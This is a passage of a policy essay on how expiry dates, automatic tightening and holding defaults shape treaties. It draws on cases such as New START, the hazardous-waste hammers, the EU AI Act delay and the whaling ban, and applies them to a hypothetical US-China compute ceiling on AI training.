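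The two governments have made little progress since. Six months after expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported no dialogue between them. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 11 November Russia and its military allies publicly regretted the failure of Putin's proposal, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

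Eight days later Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration on several subjects. Its point on nuclear weapons, two sentences long in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It sets no limits to replace those that had lapsed and, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, gives no time frame.

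There are also signs of the investment that Harstad's theory predicts. To comply with New START, the United States had converted four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so that they could not fire nuclear missiles. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty ended, Congress provided $62 million to convert them back, for work after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after expiry. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force is ready to load them if the president gives the order, although the time and money needed are unclear. These are preparations, which a government might make just to strengthen its bargaining position.

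The United States and Russia can deploy more warheads because New START let them keep uncounted warheads in storage after taking them off their missiles. The treaty did cap launchers at 800, including those not in use, so that neither side could suddenly deploy many more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each deployed arsenal could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, though it considers this highly unlikely. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, submarines many months, and some land-based missiles years.

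It is not obvious whether the United States or Russia gains more from delay. Rose Gottemoeller, the US negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington started to add warheads. China more clearly gains, since its arsenal is growing and no treaty caps it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* gives a general reason for a rising power to stay out of a treaty. A state that expects to become stronger loses by accepting terms today that will be costly to leave later. The same reasoning would apply to a country that expected to catch up in AI.

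### Battleship guns in 1937

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, between the United States, Britain and France, limited the guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. But the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. The clause was aimed mainly at Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations. Without it, the three signatories might have had to build weaker ships than Japan, which the new treaty did not bind.

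Japan refused to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain gained least from the change. It had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships, because waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed the ships, and it kept the smaller guns. The Americans had designed their next ships so that 16-inch guns could replace the 14-inch ones, and they switched to the larger guns, but the ships' armour was still designed to withstand 14-inch shells.

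The treaty did not bind Japan, so Japan did not need the higher limit. Japanese designers had been working since 1934 on ships with guns of about 18 inches, and the navy kept the guns' size secret. The increase the drafters had chosen was therefore too small to match the threat. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, the three signatories used another clause to raise the limit on a battleship's displacement from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

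This was a reasonable way to get states to accept a strict limit before they knew what an outsider would do. But it let the outsider loosen the limit for everyone by doing nothing, and Japan had no reason to help keep its rivals' guns small.

### The two-year rule for seabed mining

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for permission to mine ask the Authority's Council to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the deadline passes while an application is pending, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's mining plan, using the Convention's principles and any rules the Council has adopted by then.

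Nauru, a small island state, made this request in June 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed. The Council held extra meetings but had not adopted regulations when the two years ended on 9 July 2023. It then declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had adopted them, and aimed to finish in 2025. The text was still incomplete when the Council closed its session in July 2025.

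In principle, delay favours the applicant. The Council can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, so a single member friendly to mining could block strict rules and leave the company to apply under vague ones. But members disagreed on whether the rule obliged them to approve a plan or only to consider it. By mid-2025 nearly forty states wanted a pause or a ban on mining, and delay suited them too, as long as the Council would not approve a mine without finished regulations.

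The company never tested the rule. In March 2025 it announced it would instead seek a permit from the United States, which has not joined the Convention and has its own law on seabed mining. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company applied within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single procedure. The two-year rule had hurried the Council but had not settled what would happen if the Council missed the deadline.

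### If a compute limit expires first

If the United States and China adopted a five-year ceiling on training runs like Finke's, which lapses unless they agree on safety conditions or an extension, companies would have more incentive to prepare for larger runs as the end date approached. For example, a cluster of chips might cost 10 units, last five years, and earn 2 units a year by running existing models or 4 a year once larger training runs are legal. A company that buys the cluster at the start of year one earns 10 and breaks even. If it buys at the start of year four and the ceiling lapses, it earns 16, from two years under the ceiling and three without it. If it thinks the ceiling is equally likely to lapse or continue, it can expect to earn 13. Buying late has no advantage only if the company is certain of renewal. These numbers are invented, but the effect reinforces itself, because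 each purchase makes a lapse more profitable for the buyer and gives it another reason to oppose renewal. Finke adds that a known end date would let outside interests concentrate their lobbying around it.

A government that had stockpiled chips, and so stood to gain from delay, wouldn't have to reject the safety conditions openly. It could ask for another study in year four, much as a Council member could ask for another round of drafting on seabed mining, and wait for the date to arrive.

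The two governments might carry on as they did in 1977 if both still feared superintelligence, or if neither was ready to race. But the earlier restraint depended on satellites that could count silos. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't see whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. If the inspections lapsed along with the ceiling, each government would have to rely on the other's word. A private promise to show restraint would be much less reassuring than it was in 1977, and the temptation to break it would probably be greater, since a short lead in AI could matter more than a few extra launchers.

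Drafters who need an end date to get signatures could at least make the inspections last longer than the ceiling. They could also count chips in storage toward the ceiling, as New START counted spare launchers, so that a lapse would release less computing power at once. A government that planned to race in year six would resist both provisions, and its objections would give the other some warning.

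## Can rules that tighten automatically force a decision?

Rules that tighten automatically have sometimes forced a decision, but lawmakers have often cancelled or softened them as the deadline approached. The US Environmental Protection Agency was years late with its first hazardous-waste rules, but it issued a later set almost exactly on time because the law would otherwise have banned companies from putting the waste in the ground. The European Union, by contrast, postponed the main duties in its AI Act six days before they were due to apply.

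### What an unwelcome default can do

Contract law has a similar idea. When a contract has a gap, courts usually fill it with the term that most people in the parties' position would have chosen. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes apply a term the parties would not want, called a *penalty default*, to give people a reason to write their own. Under American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The buyer and seller can easily state a quantity, while a court would have to guess.

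A penalty default can also prompt a party to disclose information. In an English case of 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, which he had no reason to foresee. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier so in advance. Under MIRI's rule, owners must switch off chips if inspectors can't establish how they are used, which gives governments a similar reason to explain what their chips are doing.

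Courts impose penalty defaults on private parties, but governments would have to impose one on themselves, perhaps for a question they had left open because they couldn't agree on it.

In the invented treaty, automatic tightening is meant to push the governments to negotiate a better ceiling before the automatic one takes effect in 2030. This can work only if each government prefers the negotiated ceiling to the automatic one, expects the automatic one to take effect, and can't easily cancel it. Suppose they value the outcomes as follows, again with invented numbers.

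| Outcome | Reluctant government | Cautious government |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5 | 0 |
| Negotiated ceiling | 2 | 4 |
| Automatic ceiling | −4 | 6 |

If there is no automatic ceiling, the reluctant government rejects the negotiated one, because it gets 2 with that ceiling and 5 without any. Now suppose both governments believe there is a probability p that an automatic ceiling would take effect if they failed to agree. Refusing is then worth −4p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 9p, to the reluctant government, so it accepts the negotiated ceiling only if p is above one-third. Refusing is worth 6p to the cautious government, so it accepts only if p is below two-thirds. Above that, it prefers to wait for the automatic ceiling.

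If the automatic ceiling were worth only 3 to the cautious government, perhaps because nobody could fully check it, that government would accept the negotiated ceiling whatever the value of p. It would still refuse to cancel the automatic ceiling without getting something in return, since having no ceiling is worth 0. But if it preferred no ceiling to the automatic one, both governments would want to cancel the automatic ceiling when it was due to take effect, and the reluctant government would know this from the start.

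A default that everyone hates is therefore a weak threat. A default works best when someone who can keep it in force prefers it to doing nothing but would rather have a deal.

### Hazardous waste after 1984

Congress had reason to doubt that the EPA would meet deadlines. A 1976 law gave the agency eighteen months to issue its basic rules on hazardous waste, and it took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress sorted the wastes into groups and gave the EPA between 24 and 66 months to decide, group by group, how companies could safely dispose of them on land. If the agency missed a date, the law would in most cases ban land disposal of that group. People called these clauses "hammers". Porter (1986), who ran the EPA's waste programme, counted 72 deadlines in the new law, 58 of them within two and a half years. He called the hammers typically more draconian than the agency's normal requirements.

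| Group of wastes | Rule due | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| "California list" (wastes that California already restricted) | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the remaining wastes | 8 August 1988 | 17 August 1988 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | 23 June 1989 |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | 1 June 1990 |

The compliance publisher J. J. Keller lists the first three publication dates. The EPA made the last three rules effective from their due dates, although they appeared in the official journal nine to 24 days later. The same law required the agency to revise its standards for municipal landfills by 31 March 1988, but imposed no ban if it missed the deadline. Those standards came out in October 1991, three and a half years late. The contrast suggests that the threat of bans made a difference, but one comparison can't prove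 it, and the agency may have been late with the landfill standards partly because its staff were busy avoiding the bans.

The hammers changed who gained from delay. Companies that produced hazardous waste could normally carry on as before while the EPA deliberated. Now they needed the EPA to finish, because the ban would leave them with nowhere to put much of their waste. The EPA couldn't cancel the ban. Congress could, but the members who had written the law presumably preferred a ban to another decade without rules, even if most would rather have had workable treatment standards.

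The content of the rules was less impressive than the record on meeting deadlines. The law had a milder fallback for the first two thirds of the wastes. Until May 1990, a company could still put them in a landfill with certain safeguards if it certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left many wastes in the first third under that fallback. It could also postpone a ban for up to two years where there weren't enough treatment plants. In 1992 a federal court struck down parts of the last rule. An agency with a deadline may publish something incomplete, and a panel certifying AI inspection methods could do the same.

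### Budget cuts that some lawmakers could accept

In August 2011 the US Congress set a penalty default for itself. The Budget Control Act capped part of federal spending and told a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011). If Congress adopted less than $1.2 trillion in savings, automatic cuts would make up the difference. According to the Baker Institute's *Reflecting on the Budget Control Act of 2011 and Its Relevance Now*, lower interest payments would account for $216 billion of the $1.2 trillion, leaving $984 billion to cut over nine years. The cuts would be split equally between defence and other programmes, at about $55 billion a year each. The drafters expected the defence cuts to alarm Republicans and the other cuts to alarm Democrats.

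The committee gave up in November 2011 without agreeing on any recommendations. The cuts were not due until January 2013, after a presidential election that each party hoped to win, so neither party had to choose between a deal and the cuts for more than a year. President Obama made the cuts more believable by promising to veto any attempt simply to drop them. But many Republicans disliked tax increases more than defence cuts, and some wanted lower spending anyway, so they preferred the default to the deal Democrats were offering. They were like the cautious government that would rather have the automatic ceiling.

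Congress postponed the cuts until 1 March 2013 and cancelled the first two months of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The remaining cuts then took effect. Lawmakers raised the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, which undid some or all of the automatic reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?*.

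The default was still useful as the fallback in negotiations over a series of smaller deals, and at first lawmakers had to give something up for each reprieve. CSIS's *What Has the Budget Control Act of 2011 Meant for Defense?* notes that they partly offset slightly higher limits in 2013 with lower ones in 2014. The drafters had wanted one large agreement but got several temporary ones, and it may be realistic to expect the same from an AI treaty.

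### Missiles in 1983

On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983. These were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles spread over West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union therefore had four years to find out whether NATO would follow through. The ministers also offered talks on limiting missiles of this kind, above all the new Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads. Without an agreement, NATO would add weapons on its own, whereas an AI treaty would impose stricter limits. But the reasoning was similar, because the Soviet position would get worse on a known date unless the two sides agreed.

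Most NATO governments would have preferred a treaty, but they preferred deploying the missiles to leaving the SS-20s unanswered. They struggled to convince Moscow that they would deploy. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn, London and other cities, and each of the five host countries had to agree to take them. Soviet leaders could reasonably hope that Western voters would cancel the deployment for them. Meanwhile, they more than doubled their number of SS-20s, to about 350. In the summer of 1982, the chief American and Soviet negotiators privately worked out a compromise that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and no Pershing IIs, but both governments rejected it.

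The first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to go ahead with deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. Negotiations on the missiles did not resume until March 1985. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

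People still disagree about why Moscow signed. Supporters of the deployment point out that the treaty closely resembled an American proposal from 1981, which Moscow had rejected when it could still hope to stop the American missiles without giving up its own. In their view, the Soviet Union would not trade away its missiles until the American ones had arrived. Sceptics emphasise the change of leader. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the military, and in February 1987 stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. His two predecessors had faced the same deployment without making such an offer.

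Both explanations are probably partly right, since Gorbachev wanted a deal and the American missiles gave him something to ask for in return. But the date did not force a decision. It passed, NATO carried out its threat, and the agreement came four years later. If a compute limit followed the same course, it would be in force for four years against the will of a government that might be evading it.

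### A carbon charge due back in January

The EU's carbon charge on international flights is a more direct test of whether parties can easily cancel a default, because the charge is already law and returns if nobody acts. A 2008 law required airlines to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide from flights into, out of and within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). After China and the United States objected, the EU suspended the charge on flights to and from countries outside the area while the UN aviation agency, ICAO, worked on a global scheme (Brazzola, 2026, *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*).

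In 2016 ICAO agreed on a scheme called CORSIA, under which airlines buy credits from climate projects to offset emissions above a baseline, now 85% of their 2019 level. The threat of the European charge seems to have helped produce this agreement, but the agreement is weak. Brazzola reports that CORSIA credits cost about $10 to $22 a tonne, while an EU allowance costs €66 to €93. Governments can escape an unwelcome default by agreeing on just enough to satisfy whoever controls that default.

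The EU therefore attached two tests. CORSIA had to align with the Paris climate agreement, and the participating countries had to account for at least 70% of international aviation emissions (Euronews, 2026). If CORSIA failed, the European Commission had to propose extending the charge to departing flights "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. Separately, the suspension ends on 31 December 2026. Destination 2050, an airline industry alliance, warned in June that the charge would then automatically regain its wider scope.

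The European Commission found that CORSIA failed both tests. But on 17 July 2026 it proposed to charge only departing flights to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. This would include flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to New York or Beijing. Nothing would change in 2027 or 2028 (Clyde & Co, *EU-ETS*, 2026). In 2032 the Commission would judge CORSIA again and could propose to reduce the radius or to cover all departing flights (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026).

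The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) estimates that the change would cover around 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, GreenAir News reports. That is about a quarter of the 80 million tonnes that Brazzola thinks a charge on all departing flights would add. T&E's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* puts the lost revenue at about €4.2 billion.

Europe's first choice was a strong global scheme, but it preferred to leave the suspension in place rather than risk a trade dispute with the United States or China. Both had pushed back hard in 2012, so the countries best able to strengthen CORSIA had the least to fear from Europe ending the suspension. Brazzola notes that the proposed circle excludes the routes where the geopolitical consequences would be most serious. The charge would fall on flights to weaker neighbours, and even that may provoke too much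 opposition. The United States called itself "deeply concerned" although its routes were exempt, and in November Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, argued at ICAO for relying on CORSIA alone (Lampert, 2026, *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*).

The proposal had not been adopted by 20 November, and the EU institutions aim to agree on it in the first quarter of 2027. Unless they extend the suspension separately before the end of December, the full charge will return to law on 1 January. That might make no difference, because a default is easy to undo when it takes effect long before anyone has to pay. Airlines would not have to hand in allowances for 2027 until September 2028, so lawmakers could restore the suspension retroactively. They did much the same in April 2013, a few days before the allowances for 2012 were due.

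### The AI Act's missed date

The EU's AI Act also relied on dates. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 without any further decision. But companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing them.

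In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards and guidance were available. Once it found that they were, companies would have had six or twelve months to comply. If it never made that finding, the duties would have begun anyway on a backstop date. In AI roadmap terms, this was a tightening condition backed by automatic tightening. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the condition and kept the backstop dates.

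| High-risk AI | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the finding, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the finding, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* describes the adopted dates as fixed. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) and was the first set of formal amendments to the Act (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). One reason for the delay was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements began (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Cuatrecasas'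 *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses had worried about the August date for the same reason.

Lawmakers probably chose fixed dates because they are easier for companies to plan around. Fixed dates also spare the Commission from having to make a finding that industry would have lobbied it to postpone. But the duties can no longer start early. Under the Commission's own version, if it had found the standards ready on 1 February 2027, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems from the beginning of August, four months before the adopted date.

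Under both the hazardous-waste law and the AI Act, industry would suffer if the people writing the technical rules were late. Congress let its threat stand, while the EU withdrew its own in eight months. One difference is that the hazardous-waste ban would have made it illegal to put a group of wastes in the ground, which lawmakers could defend as protecting the public. Under the AI Act, duties without standards would have left companies unsure how to prove that they complied, and few lawmakers wanted to defend that. The Commission was also better placed than the EPA because it could propose delaying the law it was supposed to help carry out. Companies also help write European standards, so some of those that stood to gain from a delay were working on the standards that were late.

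Although the amending law postponed the deadline, it also added new prohibited practices, as Cooley reports. Still, the delay has probably made the next deadline less believable. Companies that paid to be ready by August 2026 spent money early that their competitors saved by waiting, so some companies will surely wait again in 2027.

### Would a government believe it in an AI treaty?

An AI treaty would have an advantage over these laws because two governments could cancel its default only if both agreed, whereas a legislature can cancel its own with a majority. A cautious government that preferred the automatic ceiling to no ceiling could refuse to cancel it.

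Unlike the EPA or a waste company subject to an American statute, the reluctant government could leave the treaty. In the invented example, the automatic ceiling was worth −4 to that government. Suppose it could withdraw instead and get 1, allowing for the rival's reaction. If p is the government's estimate of the chance that the automatic ceiling takes effect, refusing the negotiated ceiling is then worth 1p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. The government accepts the negotiated ceiling, worth 2, only if p is above three-quarters, compared with one-third when it could not withdraw. If leaving is worth more than 2, no threat of this kind will persuade it.

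Automatic limits are also weakened by problems with verification. The automatic ceiling takes effect if a panel can't certify the inspectors' methods, so governments would have to keep to a ceiling they couldn't check. A cautious government that did so might fall behind a rival that cheated, and could come to prefer having no ceiling. It would then agree to cancel the ceiling, and the reluctant government could count on this. Automatic limits are therefore least credible when compliance can't be verified, which is when the drafters would most want them.

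Automatic tightening is more promising for duties that inspectors can already check. If the 2030 certificate were late, the treaty could automatically double the number of inspections or require each state to report smaller training runs. Neither government would need to trust the other much more than before. The panel would also learn from the additional inspections, which might help it meet the condition.

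A small automatic reduction in an existing ceiling is more credible than a large one, because few governments would abandon a treaty over it. But it might achieve little. A ceiling on training runs that falls by 10% a year is at 59% of its original level after five years. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, a run at that lower ceiling can match one that would have needed about 143 times the original ceiling at the start. If the ceiling fell fast enough to offset this gain, a government might well prefer to withdraw.

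Some states could be convinced that a harsher default would take effect. If a country depends on imported chips, and the exporter's licences expire unless the two governments reach an agreement, the exporter only has to let them run out. The same applies to sanctions that return unless a vote stops them, provided other states are willing to enforce them. The United States and China are much harder to convince. Each controls its own data centres and can retaliate, and the EU's treatment of long-haul flights suggests that outsiders would exempt both.

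The United States and China would therefore have to bind their own companies. National law could make every permit for a large training run expire in 2030, so a government would need a new law or decree to let the runs continue. This would constrain the United States somewhat, because Congress is often slow to act, although it postponed the 2013 budget cuts at the last minute. It would constrain China less, because the leadership could change the rule quickly and perhaps without telling anyone.

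At present, neither government has good reason to believe that the other would let a burdensome automatic limit take effect. Soviet leaders had similar doubts about NATO until the missiles arrived. Drafters could address the governments' doubts by starting with a minor automatic step, such as extra inspections in the treaty's second year. If both governments let it happen on time, a larger step in 2030 would be easier to believe. If one asked for a postponement, the other would have a warning years before the ceiling was due.

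## What happens when limits stay until a condition for lifting them is met?

A limit that stays in force until states agree to lift it can outlast the reasons they gave for it. Governments banned commercial whaling in 1982, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catches. Scientists have been able to calculate them since the early 1990s, but the ban is still in place. The ban on mining in Antarctica has held since 1998. The Paris Agreement's ratchet is meant to make each national climate pledge stronger than the last, but many countries submitted their latest pledges late, and the pledges are weak overall.

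### Two rules that look alike

A holding default and a ratchet both keep a limit in place, but only a holding default lets the parties loosen it once they meet the lifting condition. Governments can therefore accept a strict limit early under a holding default and leave the hardest argument, over whether they have met the condition, for later. Under a ratchet, they argue most about the initial limit because they can't loosen it afterward.

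A limit that stays until a condition is met can also become almost impossible to lift if a minority can block lifting it and no longer wants it lifted, whatever the evidence.

### The promise to review whaling by 1990

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) works under a 1946 convention that aims for both the conservation of whales and the orderly development of the whaling industry. In 1982 its members set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the high seas and 1986 along the coasts. The clause setting these limits, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes in full, has no end date. Members had to keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990, they also had to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision".

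The clause therefore set a deadline for a review in which members had to consider other catch limits but did not have to adopt any. If they could not agree, the limit would stay at zero.

Governments had voted for the whaling ban for different reasons. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members could not agree on catches because the data were too uncertain, and they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could satisfy governments that worried about the data, but not those that thought killing whales was wrong.

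The IWC's scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely kill from a given stock. Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013) records that the Commission approved this Revised Management Procedure in 1994 but did not write it into the convention's binding rules. Members had agreed that an inspection scheme to make sure whalers kept to the limits must come first. This demand was reasonable because the Soviet Union had concealed huge illegal catches for decades.

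A working group started on the scheme in 1994. Seven years later, governments were still arguing about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair offered a compromise. For about the first five years, whaling would be allowed only in national waters. Most boats would carry inspectors or observers, and the ban would end on a fixed date. Some governments thought the inspections were too weak, and others objected to any link between finishing the scheme and lifting the ban.

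A whaling country could have accepted every inspection Britain wanted and still not won Britain's vote to resume commercial whaling. The British minister Elliot Morley said he would work towards a robust scheme, but he saw no need for whaling apart from some subsistence hunting by remote communities. Just Food explains that adopting the scheme would not have let commercial whaling resume, because that required a separate decision.

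In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the ban, but it lost the vote. A year later the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work. Changing a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

| Vote | For | Against | Three-quarters of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: adopt the ban | 25 | 7 | 24 |
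| 2005: adopt Japan's scheme and lift the ban | 23 | 29 | 39 |
| 2006: declare the ban no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |

The 2006 resolution was not binding, so it passed by a simple majority. If a simple majority could also have changed the catch limits, the same 33 governments might have ended the ban, but that required three-quarters of the votes, and they were 16 short. The ban also lasted because it stayed in place by default. If the 1982 clause had let it lapse in 1990 unless three-quarters voted to renew it, just over a quarter of the votes would have been enough to end it.

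Later attempts to resume commercial whaling also failed. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports that members of the International Whaling Commission blocked an attempt by several African countries and Antigua and Barbuda, and adopted a European Union resolution to strengthen the ban.

### How three countries kept whaling

The convention lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting in time. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all objected to the ban, according to WWF. Norwegian whalers had killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban. They resumed commercial whaling in 1993, when they caught 157, and their annual catch had grown to more than 700 by 2014. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says Norway has caught 14,306 whales since 1986.

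Iceland had not objected to the ban in 1982, so it needed another way out. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement that the ban would not bind it. Members had argued in 2001 about whether to accept the reservation and whether they had the power to decide, as the IWC's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) reports. Iceland offered a condition of its own, promising not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the management scheme were making progress. The talks broke down in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

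Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan continued to kill whales under scientific permits, which the convention lets each government issue to its own whalers. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as whaling for scientific research. Japan had also asked several times for a small quota for four coastal communities that the ban had hurt, according to the IWC's *Press Release* (2011).

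In 2018 Japan tried one last time to change the IWC's rules as a member. The Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018) describes Japan's proposal as a move to overturn the ban. Members did not adopt it, and Japan left the IWC in mid-2019. Since July of that year its whalers have hunted commercially in Japanese waters, but they have stopped hunting in the Antarctic, the part of Japan's programme that had angered its opponents most.

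The ban has done much of what conservationists wanted. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) credits it with preventing the extinction of several species of great whale and allowing some populations to recover. Commercial whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, an average of 29,000 a year. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024, about 1,150 a year. The ban didn't cause the whole drop, because whalers had already run short of whales in many places and the market for the meat was shrinking.

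### Did members intend a temporary ban?

There is evidence for both answers. The US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, calls the measure "a temporary ban" on its page *International Whaling Commission*. The IWC accepts that the wording implied better science might allow some catches. But the clause sets the limits at zero for the two named seasons "and thereafter", and obliges members only to consider a change. The ambiguity probably helped win votes in 1982, since governments that wanted a pause and governments that wanted whaling to end could support the same text.

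Distrust later did a lot of damage in the dispute over the whaling ban. After scientists completed the procedure for setting catch limits, whaling governments spent twelve years discussing inspections. They then learned that many members of the International Whaling Commission would not lift the ban in any case, so they had little reason to offer stricter inspections. Opponents of whaling also had grounds for distrust, because they saw meat from Japan's research programme on sale in shops and could reasonably doubt that whalers would respect a quota.

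Neither side had to break the 1982 clause for this to happen. The members who wanted a permanent ban held the review, listened to the scientists and voted no, which the text allowed. The whaling countries used exits that the convention allowed. A more precise clause would have prevented the misunderstanding, but it might not have won the 24 votes it needed.

### Antarctica: a ban with a narrow exit

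By 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica had finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. In May 1989 Australia announced it would not sign. France joined it that August, and together they proposed a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. As with whaling, the rules for permitting an activity were ready when important governments decided they did not want it at all.

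The other countries soon agreed and adopted the Madrid Protocol in October 1991. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Under Article 25, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether a given project is acceptable. This condition is purely legal and does not depend on the price of oil or on proof that mining would be harmless, although governments would no doubt argue about both.

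Until January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, the ban can be changed only if all the consultative parties (the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs) agree. After that, any of them may call a review conference. To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current voting states ratify it, including all the original 26.

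Each of those 26 states therefore has a veto. But if an amendment has not entered into force three years after the conference adopts it, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991).

The United States insisted on this exit. A draft from April 1991 would have required all consultative parties to agree to any change to the ban, even after fifty years, so one country could have kept it in force forever. In June the other 25 consultative parties were ready to sign, but the American delegation asked for more time, which delayed the ceremony, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* reported. On 3 July President George H. W. Bush accepted a revised clause, which he said protected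 Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations", according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991). A committee of the US House of Representatives later explained that the country would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case it needed the minerals, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *Antarctica’s mining ban may face meltdown, but let’s pretend everything’s chill*.

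The option to leave the Protocol makes a veto less valuable. Suppose that in 2050 a country values the ban at 10, mining under agreed rules at 4, and mining by states that have left the Protocol at 0. If it refuses to ratify an amendment, it keeps the ban only as long as nobody leaves. It should therefore ratify if it thinks the chance of a departure is above 60%. Under the April 1991 draft, it could have refused without this risk.

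No state has left under this clause, and none can before 2053, because the conference can't meet before 2048 and the three-year and two-year periods come after that. A state that wants to mine must also first persuade most of the others to adopt a mining regime. Many people wrongly believe that the ban expires in 2048. The parties regularly correct this, perhaps because the belief that a limit is about to end can encourage companies to prepare.

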